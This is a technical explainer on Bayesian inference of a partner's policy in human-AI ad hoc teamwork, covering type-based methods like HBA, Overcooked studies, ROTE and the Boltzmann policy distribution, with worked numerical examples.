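# Bayesian inference of a collaborator's policy during interaction

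## Inferring which policy a partner is following

An assistant, such as a robot or a program, can use Bayesian inference during a shared task to work out an unfamiliar partner's policy, meaning how the partner tends to act. The assistant starts with a set of candidate policies and a probability for each. Each time the partner acts, the assistant revises those probabilities and uses them to predict the partner's next move and plan its own.

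The idea comes from game theory. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, trace it to John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games in which each player has a private "type" that governs their behaviour, and to later studies of players who revise their beliefs about one another's strategies as they play. Those studies mostly concerned whether play settles into an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The problem is more practical for a household robot, which has to complete its task with whoever is in the kitchen, even though its designers control only the robot.

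### Working with a stranger

Researchers now use the term ad hoc teamwork for cooperating with a partner without having trained or agreed on conventions together. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka et al., 2010) introduced the idea with the example of several passers-by helping a cyclist who has fallen and been badly hurt in a park. They share a goal, but they have never met, some of them share no language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Another example was pick-up soccer in a foreign country, where players learn about their teammates only by watching them and trying things out.

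They also proposed a test that replaces a random member of a capable team with the new agent, then with a rival agent, and records the score each time. The comparison is repeated over many tasks and teams. Because the teammates are taken as given, the test measures a single agent.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions. First, the assistant could not coordinate with this partner beforehand, though it may know a good deal about partners in general. Second, the assistant may influence the partner, who may learn during the task, but it cannot control how the partner acts or learns. Third, everyone shares an objective, though they may also have private ones that do not conflict with it.

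Most of this work also assumes that the assistant can see what the partner does. Detecting a partner's actions is a hard problem in itself on a real robot, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, leaves it out.

### The update

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action *a* in each situation *s*. The situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a partner who learns or gets tired still has a policy. Albrecht and colleagues call a complete candidate policy a "type" and treat it as a black box that maps the history to action probabilities.

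The prior, P(π), is the probability that the assistant assigns to a candidate before seeing the partner act. The likelihood is the probability that the candidate gave to the actions the partner then took. Once the policy and the situation are fixed, each action is a separate draw, so the likelihood is a product with one factor per action. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood to give the posterior, the probability of the candidate in the light of what the partner has done:

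$$P(\pi \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t) \;=\; \frac{P(\pi)\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\sum_{\pi'}P(\pi')\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi'(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Besides the partner's actions, the full history contains the assistant's own moves and any chance events in the surroundings. The probabilities of these, given what came before, are the same under every candidate policy, so they cancel.

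To forecast the next action, the assistant averages over the candidates, weighting each by its posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$P(a_{t+1}=a \mid \text{history},\, s_{t+1}) \;=\; \sum_{\pi}\pi(a\mid s_{t+1})\;P(\pi\mid \text{history})$$

Albrecht and colleagues describe the product form of the likelihood as standard, and Mirsky and colleagues describe Bayesian updating as the dominant way of inferring a teammate's type. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) adds Bayesian updating to an agent that plans with a large language model. The candidate policies are skills, meaning stretches of task-level behaviour, and the inference does not use the language model.

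The formula requires the probability that the partner would take each action under each candidate skill, but the partner's real controller isn't available to compute it. Goel and colleagues use the assistant's controller instead, computing how probable the observed move would be if the assistant were carrying out that skill. This works to the extent that the partner moves similarly to the assistant.

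### Two cooks

Suppose an assistant shares a kitchen with a partner it has never met, and considers two policies equally likely. An onion cook fetches onions on 80% of trips and dishes on the other 20%, while a dish cook does the reverse. The assistant then sees its partner go to fetch an onion.

The onion cook has a prior of 0.5 and makes this trip with probability 0.8, so the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For the dish cook, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.50, gives the onion cook a posterior of 0.80. Further onion trips raise this posterior as follows.

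| Onion trips seen | Probability of the onion cook | Forecast that the next trip is for an onion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.79 |

The update is easier to follow in odds. Each onion trip multiplies the odds on the onion cook by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), so three trips take them from 1:1 to 64:1. A dish trip divides them by four. If the fourth trip is for a dish, the odds drop to 16:1 and the posterior goes back to 0.94. Evidence accumulates faster when the candidates act more differently, and the assistant learns nothing about which cook it is working with when both would do the same thing.

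The last column never passes 0.8, however long the run of onions. Even an assistant that is certain of its partner's policy is unsure of the next action, because the policy is partly random.

The result also depends on the prior. If the assistant had initially given the onion cook a probability of only 0.1, three onion trips would have raised it to 0.88 instead of 0.985. More observations would close that gap, but a candidate with a prior of zero would stay at zero because each update multiplies its current probability by the likelihood of the new observation.

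An assistant can act too early if it picks the most likely candidate policy and plans as if it were true. Suppose fetching a dish now gains one point if the partner comes back with an onion and loses three if the partner also comes back with a dish. After one onion trip, an assistant that assumes its partner is the onion cook expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and fetches the dish. An assistant that averages over both cooks expects 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 3 = −0.28 and holds off. After the second onion trip, the average is slightly positive, so both assistants fetch the dish. Planning around a single candidate therefore does the most harm at the start of the task, when the assistant has the least evidence about its partner.

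### Overcooked

The kitchen in the example is a simplified version of a real test based on Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simpler form of the game for research in their 2019 paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. Each cook has six possible actions: moving in any of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The test had five kitchen layouts, including one so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other and another in which neither cook can finish a soup alone.

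Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent that has learned to play well with copies of itself can also play well with people. They recorded people playing together in about 16 games per layout and trained models to copy the recorded actions, a technique known as behaviour cloning. One model served as a training partner for an agent. Another, trained on separate recordings, served as a "human proxy", standing in for a person in the tests. Agents trained only with themselves scored far worse with the proxy than with their own copies, and the agent trained with a cloned human did much better with the proxy than they did. The pattern held less strongly with 60 real players. The agent trained on human data scored highest in three layouts and roughly matched the best of the other agents in two.

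In one layout, the self-trained agents used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. Such an agent has, in effect, only one candidate for its partner's policy, its own, so no observation can change its prediction. Carroll and colleagues suggested that later agents could hold several human models and select the most likely one during play.

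In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that have used the game to study coordination with new partners. They also ran it with 73 people.

### Same goal, different habits

Inferring a policy differs from inferring a goal. A goal is an outcome someone wants, and knowing it often narrows down what they will do only slightly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to the office. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. An observer who knew the commuter's goal all along would still bet on route A for the fifth day.

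They found the same thing in recordings of people playing Overcooked. For each of three layouts, they show a player who returns to the same situation several times in one game and repeats the same inferior action each time. These cases were selected, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Artificial players also develop habits. Zhang and colleagues trained a population of agents on the same objective and found that, when standing near a pot with an onion in hand, some preferred to walk left and others to move up to the pot.

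In some tasks, the goal doesn't determine which choice a partner will make, so the only thing to learn is the partner's habit. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, put 23 pairs of people in separate rooms and asked each pair to choose the same option from a small set. A pair scored a point if both people chose the same good option. Pairs had trouble at first when two options were equally good. After five tries, they moved to a new task. On the first try of that task, they matched much more often where the two good options were the same as before than where the combination was new. They had carried over a convention, an arbitrary solution that partners happen to settle on and that can't be worked out from the scoring rules.

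An observer can find it hard to tell a partner's habits from their goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen in which tomato soup takes many extra moves, so onion soup is the better choice under the shared score. A person who keeps reaching for tomatoes may have a bad habit or may like tomatoes. Both explanations predict the same next trip, but their predictions could differ greatly if someone moved the tomatoes.

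An assistant that reasons from goals needs some assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. Under this model, a person is more likely to choose an action the more reward it brings, and errors are random and independent of one another. A single number sets how strongly reward affects the choice, from choosing at random to almost always choosing the best action.

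The model keeps the relative odds of two actions the same regardless of what other actions are available. Pitis notes that this suits distinct actions but fails for redundant ones. Suppose a cook is equally inclined to fetch onions and dishes. If someone installs a second onion dispenser beside the first, the model raises the probability of fetching onions from one half to two thirds, though nothing about the cook has changed. The model also fails for the commuter, because once the goal is known, it treats each day's error as independent of the others. Four days on route A therefore don't change its forecast for the fifth.

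### What may be a candidate

Most work on this subject uses the formula above or an approximation to it. Researchers disagree mainly about which policies to include as candidates and how much weight to give each one before the partner has moved.

Albrecht and colleagues use a fairly short list of candidate policies, called types, which might be written by an expert or extracted from data by a program. The types in such lists often have equal priors. Laidlaw and Dragan consider every possible policy and give more weight to those that earn more reward. In work on Bayesian theory of mind, the candidates are goals and beliefs, and the model derives actions from them. Interactive POMDPs also include partners who are themselves forming beliefs about the assistant, so these models are very general but require a great deal of computation. Some systems learn the space of strategies from recorded play.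 One of them, TALENTS, described in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), then identifies the partner's strategy with a method that limits regret (the reward lost by not making the better choice) instead of using Bayes' rule.

Shih and colleagues doubt that an assistant should try to model everything about a partner's beliefs and policy, because the computation soon becomes intractable. They would have it learn only the conventions. But a model can also leave out too much: an assistant that considers only the onion cook and the dish cook cannot infer that its partner wants tomato soup.

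## A fixed list of candidate behaviours

A list of two candidate behaviours is a poor representation of the partners an assistant might meet in a kitchen, and a list of ten is only a little better. Researchers who use such lists accept the gaps because a short list makes the problem small enough to solve during the task. An assistant that knew nothing about how its partner acts would have to learn the probability of each of the six Overcooked actions in every situation the kitchen can produce. If it is given ten complete behaviours, it has to learn only ten probabilities, one for each behaviour.

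A type also covers situations that have not come up yet. An assistant that only counts its partner's past actions has no basis for predicting what the partner will do the first time the pot is full. The onion cook's policy already covers that situation, so an assistant that uses types can plan several steps ahead from the start.

A type also doesn't have to be sensible. It can be a cook who always walks to the farthest onion. Albrecht and colleagues object that game theory's equilibrium predictions assume perfectly rational players, which is hard to justify for a stranger. A type can even be a cook who keeps a model of the assistant. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, note that putting this kind of reasoning inside the type is more tractable than using interactive POMDPs, which represent the nested beliefs explicitly.

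### From Harsanyi to ad hoc teams

In Harsanyi's games, the players know in advance which types exist and how likely each one is. This assumption was controversial even then, according to Albrecht and colleagues, and it clearly does not hold in ad hoc teamwork. The kind of agent that Stone, Kaminka and their co-authors called for in 2010 can use types only if its designer guesses which ones to list.

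Samuel Barrett and co-authors tried a fixed list of candidate behaviours in 2011 in the pursuit game, where a team of predators has to trap a prey on a grid. Barrett's later method, PLASTIC-Policy, uses past teams in place of hand-written behaviours. As Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the assistant keeps a record of what happened with each past team. When the current team moves, the assistant finds the moment in each record most like the situation just before the move, and compares what happened next in the two cases. The closer the match, the higher the likelihood of that team.

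The assistant then acts on a policy chosen from a prepared set instead of planning from scratch. Mirsky and colleagues consider this better when situations are too numerous or too finely graded for a planner to search. They prefer planning with individual types when the assistant has never met that combination of strangers, because a record of whole teams doesn't separate one member's habits from another's.

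### The stochastic Bayesian game

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, gave the type-based approach a general form. They combined Harsanyi's games with stochastic games, in which the players' actions move a shared world from one state to the next. The result, a stochastic Bayesian game, consists of:

- a set of states, with one starting state and some terminal states in which the task is over;
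- a set of players, each with a set of actions;
- a set of types for each player, where a type fixes both the player's payoffs and the probability of each action after each history;
- a transition function, giving the probability of each next state once all the players have acted;
- a distribution over types.

At every step, the types are drawn at random from that distribution, and each player learns only their own. The players then act at the same time, collect their payoffs and move to the next state. If the distribution puts all its weight on one type per player, the partner keeps the same behaviour throughout. Otherwise, the partner may switch between types during the game.

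The assistant knows everything in this model except the partner's real types and their distribution. In their place, it uses its list of candidate behaviours and its posterior over that list.

### How HBA chooses an action

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy called their algorithm Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). "Bellman" refers to Richard Bellman, whose equation defines the value of an action as its immediate payoff plus the value of acting well afterwards.

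HBA first computes each type's probability with the update from the previous section, which Albrecht and colleagues call the "product posterior". They prove that the forecasts eventually become correct if the partner keeps one type and that type is on the list with a positive prior.

HBA then works out the expected payoff of every action open to the assistant. With one partner, let *h* be the history so far, *s* the current state, *a* an action by the assistant and *b* an action by the partner. The probability that a partner of type θ takes action *b* is θ(*b* | *h*). The expected payoff of *a* is

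$$E(a\mid h)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid h)\sum_{b}\theta(b\mid h)\;Q(a,b\mid h)$$

The inner sum averages over what a partner of one type might do, and the outer sum averages over the types. *Q* is the long-term value of the pair of actions:

$$Q(a,b\mid h)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\Big[u(s,a,b)+\gamma\max_{a'}E(a'\mid h,a,b,s')\Big]$$

Here *T* is the transition function, *u* is the assistant's immediate payoff, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. The term after γ is the value of the assistant's best next action, calculated by applying the first equation to the longer history. HBA then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, breaking ties at random.

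The longer history also changes the posterior. When the assistant considers a possible response from the partner, it also calculates what it would then believe about the partner. Testing the partner can therefore be worthwhile.

Suppose two onions still need to be cooked. The assistant can carry an onion to the pot for 1 point, or leave it on the counter. A helpful cook would pick it up, which earns 2 points because the assistant is free to do something else. A solitary cook would ignore it, which earns nothing. The two cooks act alike in every other way, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.4 to its partner being the helpful one.

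Leaving an onion on the counter earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, while carrying it earns 1, so with a single onion the assistant should carry it. Carrying two onions earns 2 points. But if the assistant leaves the first on the counter, it learns which cook it has and can handle the second accordingly, for an average total of 0.8 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. HBA does not need to, because its expected payoff already includes the value of information. The original algorithm left this value out because it weighted all imagined futures by the assistant's present beliefs. In the example, it would value the test at 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and carry both onions. Albrecht and colleagues later put the revised beliefs into the equations. They warn that the argument assumes the partner's real type is on the list, and that deliberate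 exploration may still help an assistant that looks only a few steps ahead.

The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. Two Overcooked players with six actions each have 36 joint actions, so each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 36. Five steps produce about 60 million sequences, even without chance events.

In practice, programs sample some of these futures. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) simulated 300 futures before each move in a foraging game on a 10 × 10 grid. For each simulation, they drew a type from the posterior and kept it fixed until the simulation ended.

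### HBA against museum visitors and simulated foragers

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA at a Royal Society science exhibition in 2012 on 427 visitors with an average age of about 17. Of these, 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate (3 points each) than if both defect (1 point each). The other 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against an algorithm that learned how often the visitor chose each action, in random order. Nobody told the visitors which opponent was which.

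HBA had five hand-written types for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including a player who always cooperates and one who repeats the opponent's last move. It had six for Rock-Paper-Scissors, such as a player who avoids their own recent throws.

HBA models visitors with types, but its payoffs were statistically equal to the other algorithm's in both games. In over 28% of the Prisoner's Dilemma matches against HBA, however, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened against the other algorithm. As a result, visitor and machine together scored significantly more with HBA. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the other algorithm.

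Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute the cooperation to planning. HBA could predict how a visitor would respond in situations that had not yet arisen, while the competing method needed to observe a situation many times before its predictions were accurate. They attribute the Rock-Paper-Scissors result to a different posterior, which gives recent rounds more weight and so detects a visitor's change of strategy sooner.

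Neither game involves teamwork, though, and in Rock-Paper-Scissors one player's win is the other's loss. The same paper's closest test of teamwork used simulated partners in level-based foraging, where players of different strengths must gather around a food item to lift it. HBA collected all the food in 83% of 1,000 games, compared with 73% to 75% for three learning algorithms, even though HBA's list did not contain the partners' real types.

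Six people then played the same games in the assistant's place and finished every one. They were also more efficient than a version of HBA that knew the partners' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's much greater planning power. If they are right, even perfect inference would not have made HBA as efficient as the human players.

### Where the list comes from

The researchers wrote the lists in these tests themselves, and they admit that this can be cumbersome in a complex task. It also limits the candidates to behaviours the designer thinks of. One way to widen the list is to draw on behaviours from more people. Mirsky and colleagues report that Barrett's group took types from programs that many students had written for an assignment. Other researchers have used records of earlier teammates to train decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no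 questions.

A computer can also generate types from the rules of a game. For games with two players and two actions each, Albrecht and colleagues evolved decision trees that respond to the opponent's last three moves, and small neural networks that output the probability of one of the two actions. Selection favoured candidates that earned high payoffs and also those that differed from the others in their pool, because the trees otherwise tended to become nearly identical. This produces a varied list with little effort, but nothing in the procedure makes the candidates resemble people.

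In a newer approach, a language model writes the candidates after observing the partner's actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for the green light before crossing. Its system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of someone's actions and asks for up to 30 short Python programs that might have produced them.

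Each program predicts a single action. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder ε equally among the others, so one surprising move doesn't rule a program out. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and replaces those that correctly predicted none of the last 20 actions.

Each program's prior is the probability that the language model assigned to its text. This isn't quite a prior in the usual sense, because the model was already given the actions, which are then counted again in the likelihood. But this method allows the list to include behaviours nobody thought of beforehand.

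Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks and six possible actions. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner, and used them to control simulated agents. Ten people also acted out the scripts from descriptions, without seeing the code. A third test used agents driven by language models in a simulator of household chores, where ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

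The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly with its best language model and settings. AutoToM is a system that infers goals and beliefs.

| Whose actions | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

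ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three settings. It predicted people's next actions about as well as 25 human observers, who had first watched three other examples of the same player's behaviour. The observers were better at anticipating behaviour with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better with some repetitive movements.

A 33% success rate is still low, given that random guessing among six actions would succeed about 17% of the time. The language model also sometimes misread the behaviour. In one sample summary, it described a patrolling agent as exploring at random.

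The study supports the claim that complete behaviours carry over to new situations. After observing a scripted agent for 20 steps, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid without revising the programs or their weights. Its accuracy fell but stayed above that of every other method. ROTE takes longer than directly prompting a language model for one forecast, but much less time for a long series, because it only has to run existing code.

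Each person in the study was alone in the grid. Jha and colleagues measured how well ROTE predicts a person's behaviour, but did not test whether an assistant could use those predictions to help a partner who was responding to the assistant.

### One type, many individuals

One objection to any such list is that people of the same type still differ. Onion cooks may differ in how often they fetch onions (80% of trips or 65%, say) and in whether they notice an empty pot across the room. The designer could put every variant on the list, but three traits with ten settings each would turn one type into a thousand. Albrecht and Stone point out that the assistant would then have to store and run all these near-copies.

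One proposal is to keep a single copy of each candidate behaviour, or type, and give it adjustable parameters. After each observation, the assistant re-estimates the parameters of some types and then updates the probabilities of all of them. A more thorough alternative is to drop the list and treat every setting of a single decision rule as a type. Albrecht and Stone illustrate this in their survey with beliefs about a poker player's parameters.

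Their foraging experiment used four types of forager, two that choose their own targets and two that follow others. Each type had three parameters: the forager's strength, how far it could see, and the width of its field of view. The true type was always on the list. With the correct parameters for that type, the assistant's team finished 98% of games on a small grid and 79% on a larger one, compared with 71% and 41% with random parameters.

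Wrong parameters also made it harder for the assistant to identify the true type. On the small grid, its final probability for the true type averaged 0.975 with the right parameters but only 0.31 with random ones, barely above the initial 0.25. With random parameters, it typically ended a game with more than 90% probability on one type, often the wrong one. Suppose a forager always goes to the farthest item it can see, and the assistant overestimates how far the forager can see. The forager then keeps choosing items that seem too close, so the assistant concludes that it is following some other rule.

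Estimating the parameters during play helped, but not as much as using the correct ones. The best of three estimation methods raised the probability of the true type to 0.48, or to 0.57 with five times as many trial settings per update. Re-estimating the parameters of one type per step worked about as well as re-estimating those of all four, with roughly a quarter of the computation.

These parameters describe how a partner behaves within one task. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what the partner is able to do, so that the assistant can carry the estimate from one task to the next. They represent a partner as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each capability, such as picking up objects in the kitchen. If a partner tries an action without the necessary capability, the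 world doesn't change.

An exact likelihood would require solving a planning problem for every set of capabilities the partner might have, and 20 capabilities allow over a million sets. Instead, after each task, the assistant samples 500 sets, plans how the team would have acted under each, and keeps those whose plan resembles what happened. It estimates the probability that the partner has a capability as the share of kept sets that include it.

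In a simulated household, the method recovered the partner's capabilities almost perfectly within five tasks. It worked less well on 225 recordings of 15 people playing a version of Overcooked in which the researchers had blocked some of the players' actions. People rarely followed the planner's route, so the method rejected nearly every row, including good ones. It misjudged between 46% and 75% of the ten capabilities, depending on which were blocked.

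Tisnikar and colleagues then compared each recording with up to 50 varied plans per row and kept the row if any plan came close. This reduced the error rate to between 27% and 39%, which is clearly better than the first method but not necessarily better than assuming the partner can do everything. Two of the three sets of restrictions each removed three of the ten capabilities, so that assumption would have had a 30% error rate. The improved method's error rates on those two sets were 29% and 27%.

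Even accurate estimates of a partner's capabilities would not have been enough to predict what it would do. In Overcooked, the assistant learned to assign simulated partners fewer impossible actions, but for two of the three kinds of partner, its plans conflicted with theirs about as often as before. Many plans produce the same soup, and Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that capabilities only limit which plans are possible. They suggest also estimating preferences to predict which plan a partner will follow.

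## All policies, weighted by the reward they earn

A cook can make the same soup in many ways, but will probably repeat the one they have settled on. Laidlaw and Dragan built a prior around this tendency. It covers every possible policy, so a designer doesn't have to guess a partner's habits in advance, and it gives more weight to policies that earn more reward. The designer can compute it before the assistant interacts with anyone, using only a simulator of the task and the reward the partner is pursuing.

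Laidlaw and Dragan wanted to combine the strengths of two existing ways to model people. Behaviour cloning predicts people well, but only after training on many recorded games in the same kitchen, and the model may not work in another one. Boltzmann rationality needs only the reward, so it carries over to new kitchens more easily. But it treats errors as independent, whereas people tend to repeat theirs. Laidlaw and Dragan cite psychological research on this consistency and suggest causes such as muscle memory and limits on how much people can compute. If they are right, an assistant could learn someone's errors by watching them for a few minutes.

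### Why Boltzmann rationality can't learn a habit

Boltzmann rationality assigns a probability to each trajectory τ, meaning a complete sequence of situations and actions:

$$p_{\text{BR}}(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big\}$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, γ discounts later rewards as it does in HBA, and β sets how strongly reward affects behaviour.

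Suppose the assistant has watched its partner up to time *t* and wants to forecast the next action. If the kitchen has no chance events, the total reward is the sum of a part already earned and a part still to come. The exponential turns this sum into a product:

$$p_{\text{BR}}(a\mid \text{history},s_t)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\cdot\,\text{past}}\;\sum_{\text{futures starting with }a}e^{\beta\,\cdot\,\text{future}}}{e^{\beta\,\cdot\,\text{past}}\;\sum_{\text{all futures}}e^{\beta\,\cdot\,\text{future}}}$$

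The factor for the past cancels, so the partner's earlier actions affect the forecast only through the situation they led to. For example, a cook who has taken the long way around the counter ten times gets the same forecast as a cook in the same situation who never has.

The conclusion also holds with chance events. Laidlaw and Dragan rely on an earlier result that a single policy, the maximum-entropy policy, generates all the Boltzmann probabilities. Boltzmann rationality with a known reward is therefore equivalent to a list with one candidate policy. An assistant that was unsure of the reward or of β could still learn from past actions, but only about those two things.

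### Weighting whole policies

The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) applies the same exponential to policies instead of trajectories:

$$p_{\text{BPD}}(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}\;\mu(\pi)$$

*J*(π) is the expected return, the discounted reward that policy π earns on average. In this model, a person picks a policy once and keeps to it, so each action is evidence about later ones. The update and the forecast are the same as in the first section, except that an integral over all policies replaces the sum over a list.

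The other factor, μ, is the base measure, which sets each policy's weight before reward is taken into account. It is necessary because policies form a continuum, and there is no neutral way to spread probability over one. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities for each situation separately from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.

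The Dirichlet distribution here has one parameter, α. When α is 1, every set of action probabilities is equally likely. When α is small, most draws put nearly all the probability on one action, which describes a person who almost always does the same thing in the same situation. Large values describe someone who chooses almost evenly among all the actions.

If reward is left out, the forecast is simple. Suppose the assistant has seen its partner in the same situation *n* times, with *K* possible actions, and the partner took action *a* on *n*ₐ of those occasions. The probability of *a* next time is

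$$\frac{n_a+\alpha}{n+K\alpha}$$

The forecast for each action is its observed frequency, calculated as if the assistant had already seen every action α times. Overcooked has six actions, so a single observation of an action raises the forecast for that action from 17% to 55% when α is 0.2, but only to 29% when α is 1.

### Three routes to the office

Laidlaw and Dragan give the commuter's routes rewards of 4 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. With β = 1, Boltzmann rationality gives route B a probability of *e*⁵ / (*e*⁴ + *e*⁵ + *e*¹), or 72%, and route A 27%. Both probabilities stay the same after the commuter has taken route A for four days.

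To see what the base measure does alone, switch the reward term off by setting β to zero. The formula above then gives these forecasts for route A:

| Trips seen, all by route A | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

For example, after one trip with α = 0.2, the forecast is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. Most of the learning therefore comes from assuming that people are consistent, and α determines how fast it happens.

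Switching the reward term back on multiplies the weight of each policy by exp(β*J*). If a policy takes the three routes with probabilities *p*_A, *p*_B and *p*_C, its return for one day is 4*p*_A + 5*p*_B + *p*_C. With α and β both set to 1, the forecasts become:

| Route | Reward | Forecast before any trips | Forecast after four trips by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| B | 5 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
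| C | 1 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Any route, reward ignored | – | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The 0.73 for route A matches Laidlaw and Dragan's forecast for the fifth day. Reward has little effect here because route A is almost as good as B and much better than C. It has more effect when a commuter keeps taking route C. The assistant learns to predict that too, but more slowly, because it initially assigns a low probability to a habit that earns so little reward.

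Before any trips, the BPD gives route B a probability of 46%, compared with 72% under Boltzmann rationality. The difference comes from the many policies that mix the routes. As α approaches zero, these policies lose their weight, leaving only policies that take one route every day. The BPD's first forecast then equals the Boltzmann one, but after a single trip it predicts the same route for every later trip, whereas Boltzmann rationality has the commuter choose again each day.

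### Habits in different situations

The base measure treats each situation separately, so it does not link what a person does in one situation to what they do in another. In the exact BPD, only the return term can link them.

In a kitchen with two pots, a cook who carries onions to the top pot but waits with a dish at the bottom one delivers no soup. Policies that use the same pot for both jobs earn more reward, so they have more weight. So when the assistant sees the cook take onions to the top pot, it also raises the probability that the cook will take the dish there.

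Suppose the cook can pass each of two tables on the left or the right, and both ways take equally long. Keeping left at one table doesn't increase the reward for keeping left at the other, so the exact BPD would have to learn the two habits separately, although a human observer might well guess that this cook likes to keep left.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue for the BPD on the grounds that people take similar actions in similar situations, but its base measure doesn't account for similarity. Their program may capture some of it anyway, because it uses a neural network, and neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike. If so, the program's approximation would describe people better than the BPD itself.

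### A network in place of the prior

Overcooked has too many possible policies to store a probability for each one, since a single policy consists of six action probabilities for every arrangement of cooks, onions and pots. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a neural network that receives the current situation and a latent vector, a list of random numbers that selects one policy. Each new latent vector gives a new simulated person, who keeps that vector for the whole game.

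Their Overcooked vectors had 1,000 numbers, but two were enough in a simpler test where a walker carries apples round an obstacle. After training, one number controlled the walker's route round the obstacle to the tree and the other controlled its route back, although nothing in the training specified this split.

Training aims to make the network's distribution over policies, *q*, as close as possible to the BPD. The measure of closeness is KL divergence, the average evidence in natural-log units (nats) that a draw from one distribution gives in favour of that distribution over another. Substituting the definition of the BPD and dropping a constant leaves this quantity to maximise:

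$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big]\;-\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where *p*_base is the base measure, scaled to add up to one. The expected return pushes the network towards policies that earn points. The KL term keeps them varied, since without it the network could produce the same high-scoring policy for every latent vector.

Reinforcement learning can improve the return, but the KL term is harder because there is no formula for *q*, only samples from it. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a discriminator network to distinguish the policy network's policies from those drawn from the base measure. Its input is ten situations and the action the policy took in each. An optimal discriminator's score for a policy equals the logarithm of *q* / *p*_base, so the average score is the KL divergence. They train the policy network to earn a high return with a low score.

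The procedure resembles the training of image generators and was similarly unstable. With more than ten situations, for example, the discriminator's task became too easy and training broke down. The experiments used β = 10 because lower values led to almost no reward.

The approximation could also leave out some habits. Minimising KL divergence in this direction penalises the network heavily for producing policies that are very unlikely under the BPD, but much less for omitting likely ones, which then have a prior of zero. Laidlaw and Dragan also gave both cooks in a simulated game the same latent vector, so the prior comes from games in which both cooks have the same habits, unlike two strangers.

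### Two ways to infer the partner's policy

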